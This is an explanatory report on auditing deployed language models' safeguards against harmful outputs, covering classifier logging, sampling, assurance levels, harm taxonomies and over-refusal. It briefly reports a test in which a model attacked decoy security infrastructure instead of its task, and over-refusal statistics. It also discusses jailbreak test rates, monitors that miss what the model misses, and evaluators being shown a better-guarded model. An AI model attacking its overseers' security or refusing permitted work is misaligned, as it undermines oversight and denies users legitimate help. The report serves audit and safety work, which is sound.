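# External audit of how deployed language models handle harmful outputs: the records, taxonomies, metrics and red-team data it needs

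## How deployed models limit harmful outputs, and what an audit checks

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude around these models. The models can produce harmful outputs, which are responses that break a stated content policy or fall in a named category of harm, such as a convincing fraud letter or encouragement to someone who is thinking of suicide. Safeguards are measures against harmful outputs, ranging from training a model to refuse some requests to closing a user's account.

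Companies publish figures and descriptions to show that their safeguards work. In an external audit, an independent party checks such claims against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Interest in audits rose sharply in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily pledged in late September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed laws the same month on standards for evaluators and on a registry of them. A state panel is due to advise in November on whether to require evaluators embedded inside the companies. Much of what auditors and evaluators can establish will depend on records that a company began keeping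 long before the audit.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells a consumer chatbot that they want to hurt themselves and asks how. The company's handling of that message starts months earlier, with a written rule. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Usage Policy that defines how people may and may not use the model. Staff consider possible harms along five dimensions (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy), and outside specialists in fields such as mental health and child safety stress-test the policy by giving the models difficult prompts. The records from this step can include dated versions of the policy, detailed guidance for the people who apply it, and the specialists' findings with the changes that followed.

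The next safeguard is training, in which developers teach a model to decline certain requests. But a flat refusal is often the wrong response to a message about self-harm. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a provider of online crisis support, on when and how Claude should respond to such messages, so that it would not refuse to engage or misread what the person meant. An auditor who only counted refusals would score "I can't help with that" as a success. The useful records are the written description of the desired behaviour, an identifier for each model version, and each version's test results.

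The operator of a product then places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation. Editing even one sentence of it can suddenly alter the model's behaviour. An auditor therefore needs every version of the prompt, with the dates it was live and the products that used it.

When the user's message arrives, one or more classifiers may score it. A classifier is a separate model whose output can trigger a block, a flag or a review. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each to detect one type of harm. If one is triggered, the system can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation, which the company calls response steering, or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes similar automated checks on prompts, completions and uploads,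 which typically end in a warning or a block. For each message, the system could store the classifier's version, its score, the threshold in force and the action that followed.

After the model writes its response, an output classifier may check the text before the user sees it. The record at this point consists of the conversation, the model version, the settings and the output classifier's decision. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a research design for small language models, illustrates what a complete log would hold. Its system handles each request in four stages, which admit or reject the input, classify the user's intent, retrieve supporting material, and release or block the output. Every stage writes an explicit decision into a "Decision Trace" for that request. The rules and thresholds are in configuration files outside the model, so the operator can revise them without retraining. An auditor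 therefore cannot tell from the model's version number which safeguards were in force on a given day, and the configuration needs its own history. Auditors call such a history an audit trail if it is in time order and later changes to it can be detected.

Some conversations go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff who assess a flagged conversation or account in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. For child sexual abuse, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* specifies that experts review content only when a classifier flags it, so a conversation that every classifier misses never reaches a reviewer by that route. Conversations can also reach reviewers by other routes. OpenAI accepts reports from people who come across a shared chat, and Anthropic summarises individual interactions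 and searches the summaries for misuse that shows up only in aggregate. A reviewer can record a verdict, the reason for it, the date and the policy version applied.

The last layer is action against a user's account. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. OpenAI also uses temporary safety suspensions and lets users appeal warnings and closures. These actions are easy to count. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported about 52,000 appeals against bans and 1,700 overturned bans, or roughly 3% if the two counts cover the same cases. That ratio excludes users who were wrongly banned but didn't appeal, and users who broke the policy but kept their accounts.

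A refusal looks much the same to the user whichever layer caused it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often individual safeguards led to over-refusal, the refusal of a request that the policy allows. On 100 harmless prompts, the rates ranged from 8% to 39%. Two simple text filters had the lowest rate, but they blocked none of the harmless prompts, and the undefended model refused 8% by itself. The highest rate came from an added prompt that primed the model to refuse. It blocked nothing directly and added refusals only by making the model turn away questions it would otherwise have answered. Without a log for each layer, a tester would blame the filters for refusals that came from the model.

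Layers can also fail together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of attempts in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model past its own refusals. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's rate leaves 8.5% of attempts for other layers to stop. A classifier that misses one attempt in ten would let 0.85% of all attempts past both layers if its misses were independent of the model's. If it missed every attempt the model failed to refuse, 8.5% would get past both, and the classifier would have added nothing. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states a finding near the 8.5% end of that range. An auditor therefore needs the results of all layers on the same requests, because separate success rates don't show how often the layers fail together.

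### What makes an examination an audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the Institute of Internal Auditors' definition of assurance, which is evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. An audit is the procedure that produces such a statement. The auditor checks a claim against a standard. For example, the claim might be that a self-harm classifier scored every message in a company's consumer app between April and June, and the standard might be the company's written rule on where the classifier must run. The auditor gathers evidence, reaches a conclusion and states how much confidence it deserves, given the auditor's time, access and independence.

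Reperformance, a term from financial auditing, means that the auditor repeats a test or a control to see whether the reported result comes out again. How much an auditor can repeat depends on what the company or researcher hands over. For example, the data release for *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* contains the prompts with their scores, the compliance labels, the harm grades and a script for every table and figure, but the model's completions are available only on request. An outsider can recompute the tables from the public files, but would have to read the completions to find out whether the harm grades were right.

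Before sampling the records, an auditor checks that they are complete, meaning that they cover everything they should. Sampling means examining some records to draw a conclusion about all of them. If a share *p* of records contains a failure, a random sample of *n* records contains none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. An auditor who finds no failure in 300 records can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of records fail. In a product with ten million conversations a month, 1% is 100,000 conversations. This calculation requires a random sample from a complete list. If one product never wrote to the log, no sample from the log will reveal that product's failures.

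A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. People can compare its scores across models, but the procedure doesn't establish that the tested model is the one users reach. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful outputs in order to find its failures. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts proves little, and neither result gives the rate of failure in ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot at NIST, the US standards agency, that separated the methods for similar reasons. The pilot put seven applications from five organisations through model testing and red teaming as separate levels.

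Companies run both kinds of test themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra handles difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on test material taken from real use and human red teaming. It also claims that Astra does better on unsafe requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. This may well be true, but OpenAI picked the requests and defined "safely", and readers cannot repeat the comparison. An auditor would check these claims against the test files.

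Auditors can be more or less independent of the company they audit. Gomez and colleagues argue for an internal audit department that reports to the board. Such a department would have wide access but would remain part of the company. Outside evaluators are not fully independent either, because they sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, raised this conflict of interest with Jefferson Public Radio.

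### Taking a safety claim apart

The statement "Our model handles self-harm requests safely" contains at least five separate claims, so no one can check it as it stands. A company could be right about four of them and still fail its users on the fifth.

An audit needs a written definition of a safe response that predates the responses being audited and is detailed enough that two trained readers would usually agree on a given case. On self-harm, for example, a person in distress, a nurse asking about warning signs and a novelist working on a scene need different answers. If the policy only bans "promoting self-harm" in general terms, the auditor has no standard for judging most real conversations.

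*The safeguard runs on all traffic.* This claim is about completeness, and whether it holds can vary by product. Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets those customers decide whether to pass on identifiers for their users, and suggests extra safety filters they can enable. The same model may therefore have fewer safeguards in one app than in another. An auditor can compare the number of messages a classifier should have checked with the number of decisions it logged. If a company served ten million messages that its self-harm classifier should have checked, and the classifier logged 9.4 million decisions, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 600,000.

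An audit has to test whether the safeguard works when it runs, measuring both the harmful outputs that pass and the acceptable requests that the system rejects. The share of all harmful outputs caught is the safeguard's coverage multiplied by its effectiveness. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful outputs in the traffic it checks, but checks only 90% of traffic, catches 85.5% of harmful outputs overall, assuming that the unchecked traffic resembles the rest.

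A company whose reviewers see only what a classifier has flagged will find false alarms but few of the harmful outputs the classifier missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone must read a random sample of unflagged conversations. The sample size needed depends on prevalence, meaning how often the harm occurs in real use. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contains a bad response to a self-harm request, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no such case about nine times in ten. Auditors can find more cases by sampling more heavily from conversations that mention the subject, as long as they correct for this in the final estimate. User complaints and incident reports also help, but they can't replace random sampling because many people never complain.

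*Failures are fixed.* The evidence is a set of records that link each finding to a decision, a change and a new test. For example, evaluators determined that Anthropic's computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, could make spam easier to produce and spread. Before releasing the tool, the company built new detection and enforcement, including a way to disable it for suspicious accounts. OpenAI repeats earlier successful jailbreaks as regression tests to make sure they stay fixed. An auditor would sample old findings from the company's red-team dataset, the stored record of its red teaming, and trace what happened to each one. However, outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools alongside the testing, according to Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company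 Behavior*, 2026).

### Why the deployed system is the thing to audit

All but the first of these claims concern the system that users reach, which is the model together with its prompts, filters, monitoring and staff. Testing the model alone can overstate or understate the risk of the deployed system. OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that these figures do not describe normal production use. Conversely, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still contribute to harm once a developer gives it tools and lets it work through many steps.

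The system around a single model also varies by account and product, and the set of products changes over time. For accounts that it rates as higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests. When a monitor pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action, while on the API the task stops. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests, to cover a line of always-on agents running on the same model. An earlier finding about the chatbot would not automatically hold for those agents.

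Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now directs the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues for going further and auditing the organisation as a whole. He discussed the idea on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). He and his co-authors had made the case at length in January 2026, listing ways in which a correct finding about one component misleads people about the company. An auditor may examine the safest product and miss a riskier one. The configuration may change after the test, for instance when someone relaxes a filter threshold. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. A company may also defend its public interface well but its model weights poorly, and a thief who stole the weights (the model's numerical parameters) could run the model with no safeguards at all.

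Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds new sources of variance, and called the result "a mess". But in a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, assurance from model-level audits decays fastest, because jailbreaks and models keep changing. Logging, access controls and monitoring, which system-level audits cover, change more slowly and can be checked with ordinary IT audit skills. System-level audits also test controls in live production. They therefore seem better suited to supporting claims about harmful outputs, while bare-model tests work well for showing what would happen if every other layer failed.

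### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so readers of their reports need to know what evidence each one used. The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and his co-authors includes a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL). It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that arise between people and AI systems, such as the facilitation of self-harm. In the table, black-box access means an auditor can only query a model, white-box access means the auditor can inspect its weights and internal activations, and grey-box access lies in between.

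| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box queries to several model versions, classifiers switchable on and off, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation; basic safeguard failures | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
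| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, incident information, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misrepresentation; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
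| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and systems with safeguards removed | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage's group considered the cost figures very uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, but gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for them if heavy investment began soon. They also conceded that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value.

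An assurance level expresses how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the system is, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The lower two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, are suited to catching error and carelessness, and differ from the upper two mainly in how they treat deceit. A company could in principle give evaluators a better-guarded model than the public gets. Rozenshtein and Brundage called this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. AAL-2 partly addresses the problem because the auditor checks that the audited model matches the deployed one, but it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

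For the self-harm claim, an AAL-1 auditor could read the rule and test whether the safeguards work on the auditor's own prompts. The auditor would still largely have to trust that the company finds and fixes its failures. At AAL-2, the auditor can check this using incident information and interviews with the staff who handled the cases. Even then, the auditor cannot easily confirm that a classifier covers all traffic, because neither test queries nor logs of training and testing show what share of other people's conversations passed through it. To confirm this, the auditor needs terms of engagement that require the company to provide production counts for each product.

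## Harm taxonomies and content policies: the standard for judging an output

Production counts give an auditor the denominator of a violation rate, which is the share of responses that break the policy. The numerator depends on the definition of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models sort the same 300 requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. The requests sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or help with automated decisions about people. Llama 3.3 labelled 81% of them safe, and Gemma 3 labelled 13% safe. Much of the gap came from the dual-use label, which Gemma gave to 59% of the requests. An auditor using Gemma's labels would count 87% of the requests as unsafe if dual-use requests were included, and about 28% if they weren't.

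To settle such questions in advance, an audit needs a harm taxonomy (a list of defined harm categories) and a content policy that sets what is allowed within each category. Several kinds of each exist, built for different purposes.

### Four kinds of list

MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium, wrote the AILuminate standard for a public benchmark of chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories in three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. Specialized advice and sexual content are "contextual", meaning they may be harmless in some products.

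Most of AILuminate's rules depend on what a response does. For example, a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Some categories have their own tests. Defamation, for instance, must be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Graders judge the response and use the prompt only as context. If a case is truly ambiguous, they assume benign intent. They also allow fictional characters to say things that the chatbot itself may not.

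Safety classifiers have about as many categories but much shorter definitions, often one line each. Llama Guard, Meta's family of open classifiers, began with six categories and later adopted a 13-hazard list from MLCommons, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Other classifiers define their categories by topic. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) collects definitions from 17 safety taxonomies. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety defines self-harm as language related to physical actions intended to injure or kill oneself. A crisis counsellor's reply would fit that definition as well as an incitement would. Flags based on such a definition may be fine for deciding which conversations a person should review, but an auditor can't treat them as a count of violations.

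*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents another classifier, describes its taxonomy as the encoding of one deployment policy and says that operators with a different policy should relabel the data and retune the model. Its published breakdown omits one policy category with 2,948 training examples, so outsiders cannot check that category.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) builds its taxonomy from risks that governments and companies had already written down. Researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line and without help from language models. They arranged the risks in four levels of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The figure of 314 overstates the taxonomy's detail, because 72 of those categories come from pairing privacy violations with types of personal data, and another 60 from pairing kinds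 of discrimination with protected characteristics. Entries such as "Bullying" also come without a rule for telling bullying from a rude joke. The taxonomy is better at exposing gaps in policies. All the company policies mentioned harassment, but no company covered more than six of the 11 finer risks that the taxonomy lists under it.

An auditor would start with company usage policies, but these are awkward for grading outputs because they mostly regulate customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 15 groups of prohibitions for all users, requirements for high-risk uses such as medical and credit decisions, and guidelines for certain products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, has five headings with short entries. A user who asks for a method of self-harm breaks both policies, even if the model responds perfectly. A model can also give a dangerous answer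 to someone who has broken no rule. The auditor therefore also needs the company's instructions on how the model should respond. For self-harm, Anthropic refers readers to a separate protocol.

### A question about an overdose

A user who asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller counts as an overdose might be a parent who has found an open packet or someone considering suicide, and both might use exactly the same words.

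| Standard | Where the question probably falls | Response the standard calls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Specialized advice, or suicide and self-harm | Information with a disclaimer, or a refusal; nothing that enables self-harm |
| Llama Guard 3 | Specialized advice, self-harm, or safe | None: the operator decides what follows a label |
| AIR 2024 | Self-harm, or advice in heavily regulated industries | None |
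| Anthropic's usage policy | Permitted as general information; high-risk if the answer recommends a dose for one person; prohibited if the user wants a method of self-harm | Review by a qualified person and disclosure of AI use for personal dose advice |
| OpenAI's usage policy from 20 November 2026 | Prohibited if it promotes or facilitates self-harm | None stated |

Under AILuminate's rules, a reply would pass if it gave the limit printed on the packet, urged the user to call emergency services if anyone had exceeded it, and recommended asking a pharmacist. Without any disclaimer, it could fail as unqualified medical advice. But graders are told not to evaluate specialized advice for accuracy, so a reply with the wrong limit and a disclaimer would also pass. A refusal would pass too, even if the user was the parent. An audit of a health product would also need clinicians to check the content.

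Llama Guard's label depends on which feature of the exchange it detects. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) summarises the specialized advice category in Llama Guard 3 Vision as covering financial, medical and legal advice and guidance on unsafe activities. The summary has no exception for disclaimers, so a classifier could flag the reply that AILuminate accepts. In AIR 2024, the two candidate categories are in different top-level branches, and two careful people could classify the question differently. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns that taxonomy into a benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues criticise it, among other benchmarks, for treating refusal as the only desired response.

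Anthropic's policy distinguishes explaining how a treatment works from applying it to one person's circumstances. A question about a medicine moves from the first category to the second if the user adds their weight and the number of tablets already taken. The policy then requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it. A clinic's software can meet that requirement, but it's hard to see how it applies to a frightened person typing into the Claude app at night, and an auditor would have to ask Anthropic for the guidance its own staff use.

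Whether an output breaks OpenAI's policy may depend on the date. Practice Source quotes the October 2025 policy as prohibiting tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The November 2026 version instead prohibits building or offering AI tools that give *others* such advice. The new wording doesn't seem to cover a person asking ChatGPT about their own medication, though the old wording arguably did. OpenAI's changelog mentions clarified requirements for high-stakes uses but not this edit, and *We're updating our Usage Policies* doesn't mention it either, so an auditor has to compare the full texts.

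### How much labellers disagree

People and models apply even a written standard differently. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when violations are rare. If two graders each mark 2% of responses as violating at random, they will agree about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, for two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha, for any number. Both correct for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

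In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of model responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o's responses to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. A later study of eight model releases, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), found that most disagreements were over whether a response was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and that raters almost never split between the two ends of the scale. When most ratings cluster at the harmless end, alpha can be low even if raters give similar scores, so the 0.53 may partly reflect how few of Claude's responses were harmful. For an auditor, a count of severe outputs is likely to be more reliable than a count of all harmful ones.

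An output's safety label also depends on who rates it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents safety ratings of chatbot conversations by a deliberately varied pool of raters, and finds much more disagreement than a uniform pool would give. *SimBench* (2025) describes one part of the dataset as having 990 conversations and 173 raters from the US and India, with about 72 responses to each question. *DICES Dataset* concludes that such disagreement challenges the practice of assigning each item one "gold" label. AILuminate, by comparison, takes its human labels from a majority vote of three raters. If 40% of all suitable raters would call a response harmful, a panel of three drawn at random will call it harmful about 35% of the time. A second panel could easily reverse the first, and nobody could tell from the recorded label that the case was close.

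Better instructions help annotators agree. For *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, three of the researchers discussed the labels, extended the definitions and picked examples before they independently labelled 1,000 responses. Their pairwise kappas were 0.91 to 0.95. They were colleagues working in a narrow field, so a large contract workforce probably won't match them. They still disagreed when someone overlooked a short warning inside a long answer, or when the line between a harmless response and a refusal was blurred.

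Graders can also agree closely and still share a mistake. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares people with nine language models on hate speech in online comments. On the main hate speech question, alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the people, but the models' average kappa with the median human answer was only 0.70. An auditor who replaced human graders with several models might get more consistent labels that are no closer to what people consider hateful.

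Specialised safety classifiers also disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66 on the same answers, while their kappas with ShieldGemma were 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers than the other two on cyberattacks and financial crime, and more on chemical weapons and explosives. The trends were still broadly consistent when averaged over many answers. Changing the classifier may therefore not affect which of two systems is found to be safer, but it will probably change the measured violation rates.

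Some of this is grader error, which an auditor can estimate and correct for. The rest is disagreement about the rule. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their six models grade responses to the advice requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of them unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Training graders to read responses better would not resolve that disagreement, because someone has to decide whether the advice is allowed. The models generally agreed more on violence, where the rule is less disputed.

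If a category is badly defined, every grader can fail on it. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that all the classifiers it tested, which ranged from 4 million to 8 billion parameters, failed on "harmful advice". They found only about 14% of the cases. Mostly they labelled the advice safe, because it didn't read as harmful in isolation, or labelled it by the illegal act it concerned. The paper attributes the failure to the category, because advice is a way of contributing to an act and so overlaps with the categories for the acts themselves, as it does in the overdose question.

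### Translating between taxonomies

A company that uses its own categories can publish a table that maps them to an outside list. Such tables are useful, but they rarely let anyone convert results from one set of categories to the other. *Shieldstral* (2026) deliberately trained and tested its classifier on separate taxonomies. Ten of the 12 top-level test categories had a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy, but at the most detailed level, no category matched one-to-one. The training taxonomy had 15 categories for hate, compared with four in the test taxonomy, and it put all crime under one heading, which the test taxonomy split into three.

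A category in one harm taxonomy doesn't always have a single match in another. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps 11 safety classifiers to one taxonomy and splits OpenAI's "hate/threatening" between hate and violence. In a similar table in *LionGuard 2* (2025), misinformation and the promotion of extremist content have no counterpart. If a company translated its violation counts using tables like these, it would count some outputs twice and drop others. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine datasets into 15 categories and relabelled everything, because mapping the old labels directly introduced mismatches and noise. An auditor can do the same on a smaller scale by regrading a sample of the company's outputs under the outside definitions.

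### What an auditable policy needs

Each definition needs examples that fall just inside and just outside it. AILuminate pairs acceptable with unacceptable responses in every category. Anthropic's exclusions give examples of permitted medical information, but OpenAI's public entry on self-harm is a single line without examples. For the overdose question, a usable policy might permit giving the dose limit printed on the packet with advice on emergency help, and prohibit giving amounts to someone who has just said they want to die. It should also cover the harder case of a user who sounds distressed but hasn't mentioned suicide.

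The policy also has to state the correct response for each kind of case, such as a refusal, a partial answer, or an answer with crisis contacts, and which responses graders should count as failures. Otherwise a company can improve its violation rate by having the model refuse everyone who mentions an overdose. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "Controversial", alongside safe and unsafe, for cases that reasonable policies would treat differently. With this label, an auditor can report the violation rate both with and without those cases.

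Severity grades keep a tasteless joke from counting as much as instructions for suicide. Each grade needs a definition. Shieldstral's training taxonomy has four severity tiers and its test taxonomy has three, so a "tier 3" rating can't be interpreted without the document that defines it. AILuminate 1.0 grades responses only as violating or not, although its creators list a graded scale as a possible improvement. They also commissioned Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford, to try a method based on how strongly a user's message suggests suicidal thinking. Psychiatrists there annotated unacceptable responses that an ordinary annotator might miss.

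Every rule needs an effective date, because an auditor has to judge an output by the policy in force when the model produced it. OpenAI's public changelog goes back to February 2021. Anthropic keeps replaced versions online with their dates, including its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) and its *Usage Policy* (2024). Auditors can check a company's own archive against outside copies. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, captured Anthropic's latest policy on 21 October 2026, before its printed effective date of 12 November. The site also published a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them.

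Public archives don't include the internal guidance that graders and classifiers use. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that receives its policy as an input each time it runs, so a log of its decisions is of little use unless it identifies the policy text used for each one. The harm tags in the company's red-team data should use the same category codes and version numbers as the policy, so that an auditor can trace a finding to the rule.

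A mapping to an outside taxonomy also needs a version number, because "based on MLCommons" could refer to either the 13 hazards of version 0.5 or the 12 categories of AILuminate 1.0. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* explains that the version 0.5 benchmark tested only seven of the 13 hazards.

### Should every company use the same taxonomy?

The main argument for a single taxonomy is that it lets readers compare companies. If one company counts medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation and another doesn't, violation rates of 2% for the first and 1% for the second don't show which model produces more harmful outputs. A company that assesses its own model can also lower its rate by narrowing its definitions. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, adopts the MLCommons categories for a similar reason, but notes that many organisations still use their own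 definitions.

Companies would need to share examples and graders as well as category names, because graders who work from the same names still reach different verdicts. They would also have to accept the weight that a shared list implicitly gives each category. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts in each category, so defamation affects the overall grade as much as child sexual exploitation does. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of safety classifiers, rejected some existing taxonomies because they had several entries for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment. Comparing companies category by category avoids most of the weighting problem.

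The most practical objection is that harm depends on context. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that definitions of harm differ between companies, products and uses, and that a classifier using the wrong definitions will block acceptable outputs and miss harmful ones. For example, a fiction app and a homework helper for children shouldn't have the same rule on sexual content. AILuminate handles this by letting implementers switch off contextual categories, which seems reasonable as long as the audit report lists which ones were off and why.

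Cultural differences are harder to accommodate. AILuminate acknowledges that its guidelines were written in American English, follow US norms and had no public comment period. MLCommons now also offers the safety tests in French and Chinese, but version 1.0 was designed to apply the same policy in every language. Adopting every government's categories could make an audit enforce censorship. AIR 2024 includes the category "subverting state power", which it says amounts to censorship when Chinese regulators make companies enforce it. A smaller set of shared categories looks more promising. In the AIR 2024 comparison, every company policy covered privacy violations and harassment, and all but one covered child sexual abuse material. An auditor could apply the shared categories to every company and use each company's own policy and local law for other kinds of harm.

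Any fixed list will also miss new harms. AILuminate 1.0 leaves out bias and tests only single exchanges, so it can't detect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. Companies can revise their policies faster. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* added a section on malicious hacking as the company's models became better at acting on their own. A common taxonomy can have scheduled revisions too, though each one breaks the comparison with earlier years. Grading the same sample under both versions would show how much of a change in the violation rate came from the definitions.

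Finally, companies learn to pass a test that everyone uses, so MLCommons keeps its official prompts and the details of its automated grader secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, and that every model tested did worse against deliberate attacks. But secret prompts don't stop a company from satisfying a weak rule on paper. It could attach a disclaimer to every medical answer and pass the specialized advice category without improving the advice. To catch this, an auditor would have to give clinicians medical answers from the company's real traffic and ask them whether following the advice would harm someone.

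## Tests with fixed prompt sets: violation rates, refusals and grader error

Companies often test a model on a fixed set of prompts and count the bad answers before they look at any real traffic. Anthropic's research post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. To check such a claim, an auditor has to know how the company calculated the score and how much of it could be due to chance or grading error.

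### Violations and refusals

A violation rate does not measure over-refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed prompts that the model refuses. A test therefore needs both prompts that the model should refuse and prompts that it should answer, labeled beforehand.

A company can lower its model's violation rate by making the model refuse more requests, including allowed ones. At the extreme, a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to 2% of disallowed requests and refuses 30% of allowed ones, while model B's rates are 5% and 4%. On the violation rate alone, A looks better. But if one request in 1,000 in real use is disallowed, then in a million requests A would produce 20 harmful outputs and wrongly refuse about 300,000 requests, while B would produce 50 and wrongly refuse about 40,000.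 Choosing A therefore means refusing roughly 8,700 more legitimate requests for each harmful output avoided. That might be worth it if the harmful outputs are instructions for making a nerve agent, but almost certainly isn't if they are tasteless jokes.

One way to combine the two rates is to subtract the refusal rate on allowed prompts from the refusal rate on disallowed ones. If A and B refuse every disallowed request that they don't answer harmfully, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.91. A model that refuses everything scores zero, which is an improvement on the violation rate, where the same model would get a perfect result. But the score weights both kinds of error equally, so a company should publish both rates and let readers weigh them.

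Refusals are also a poor measure of safety. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests and withhold operational details. A grader that only looks for refusals would count such a partial answer as a violation. For self-harm, an auditor also needs to count responses that broke no rule but failed to help a person in distress.

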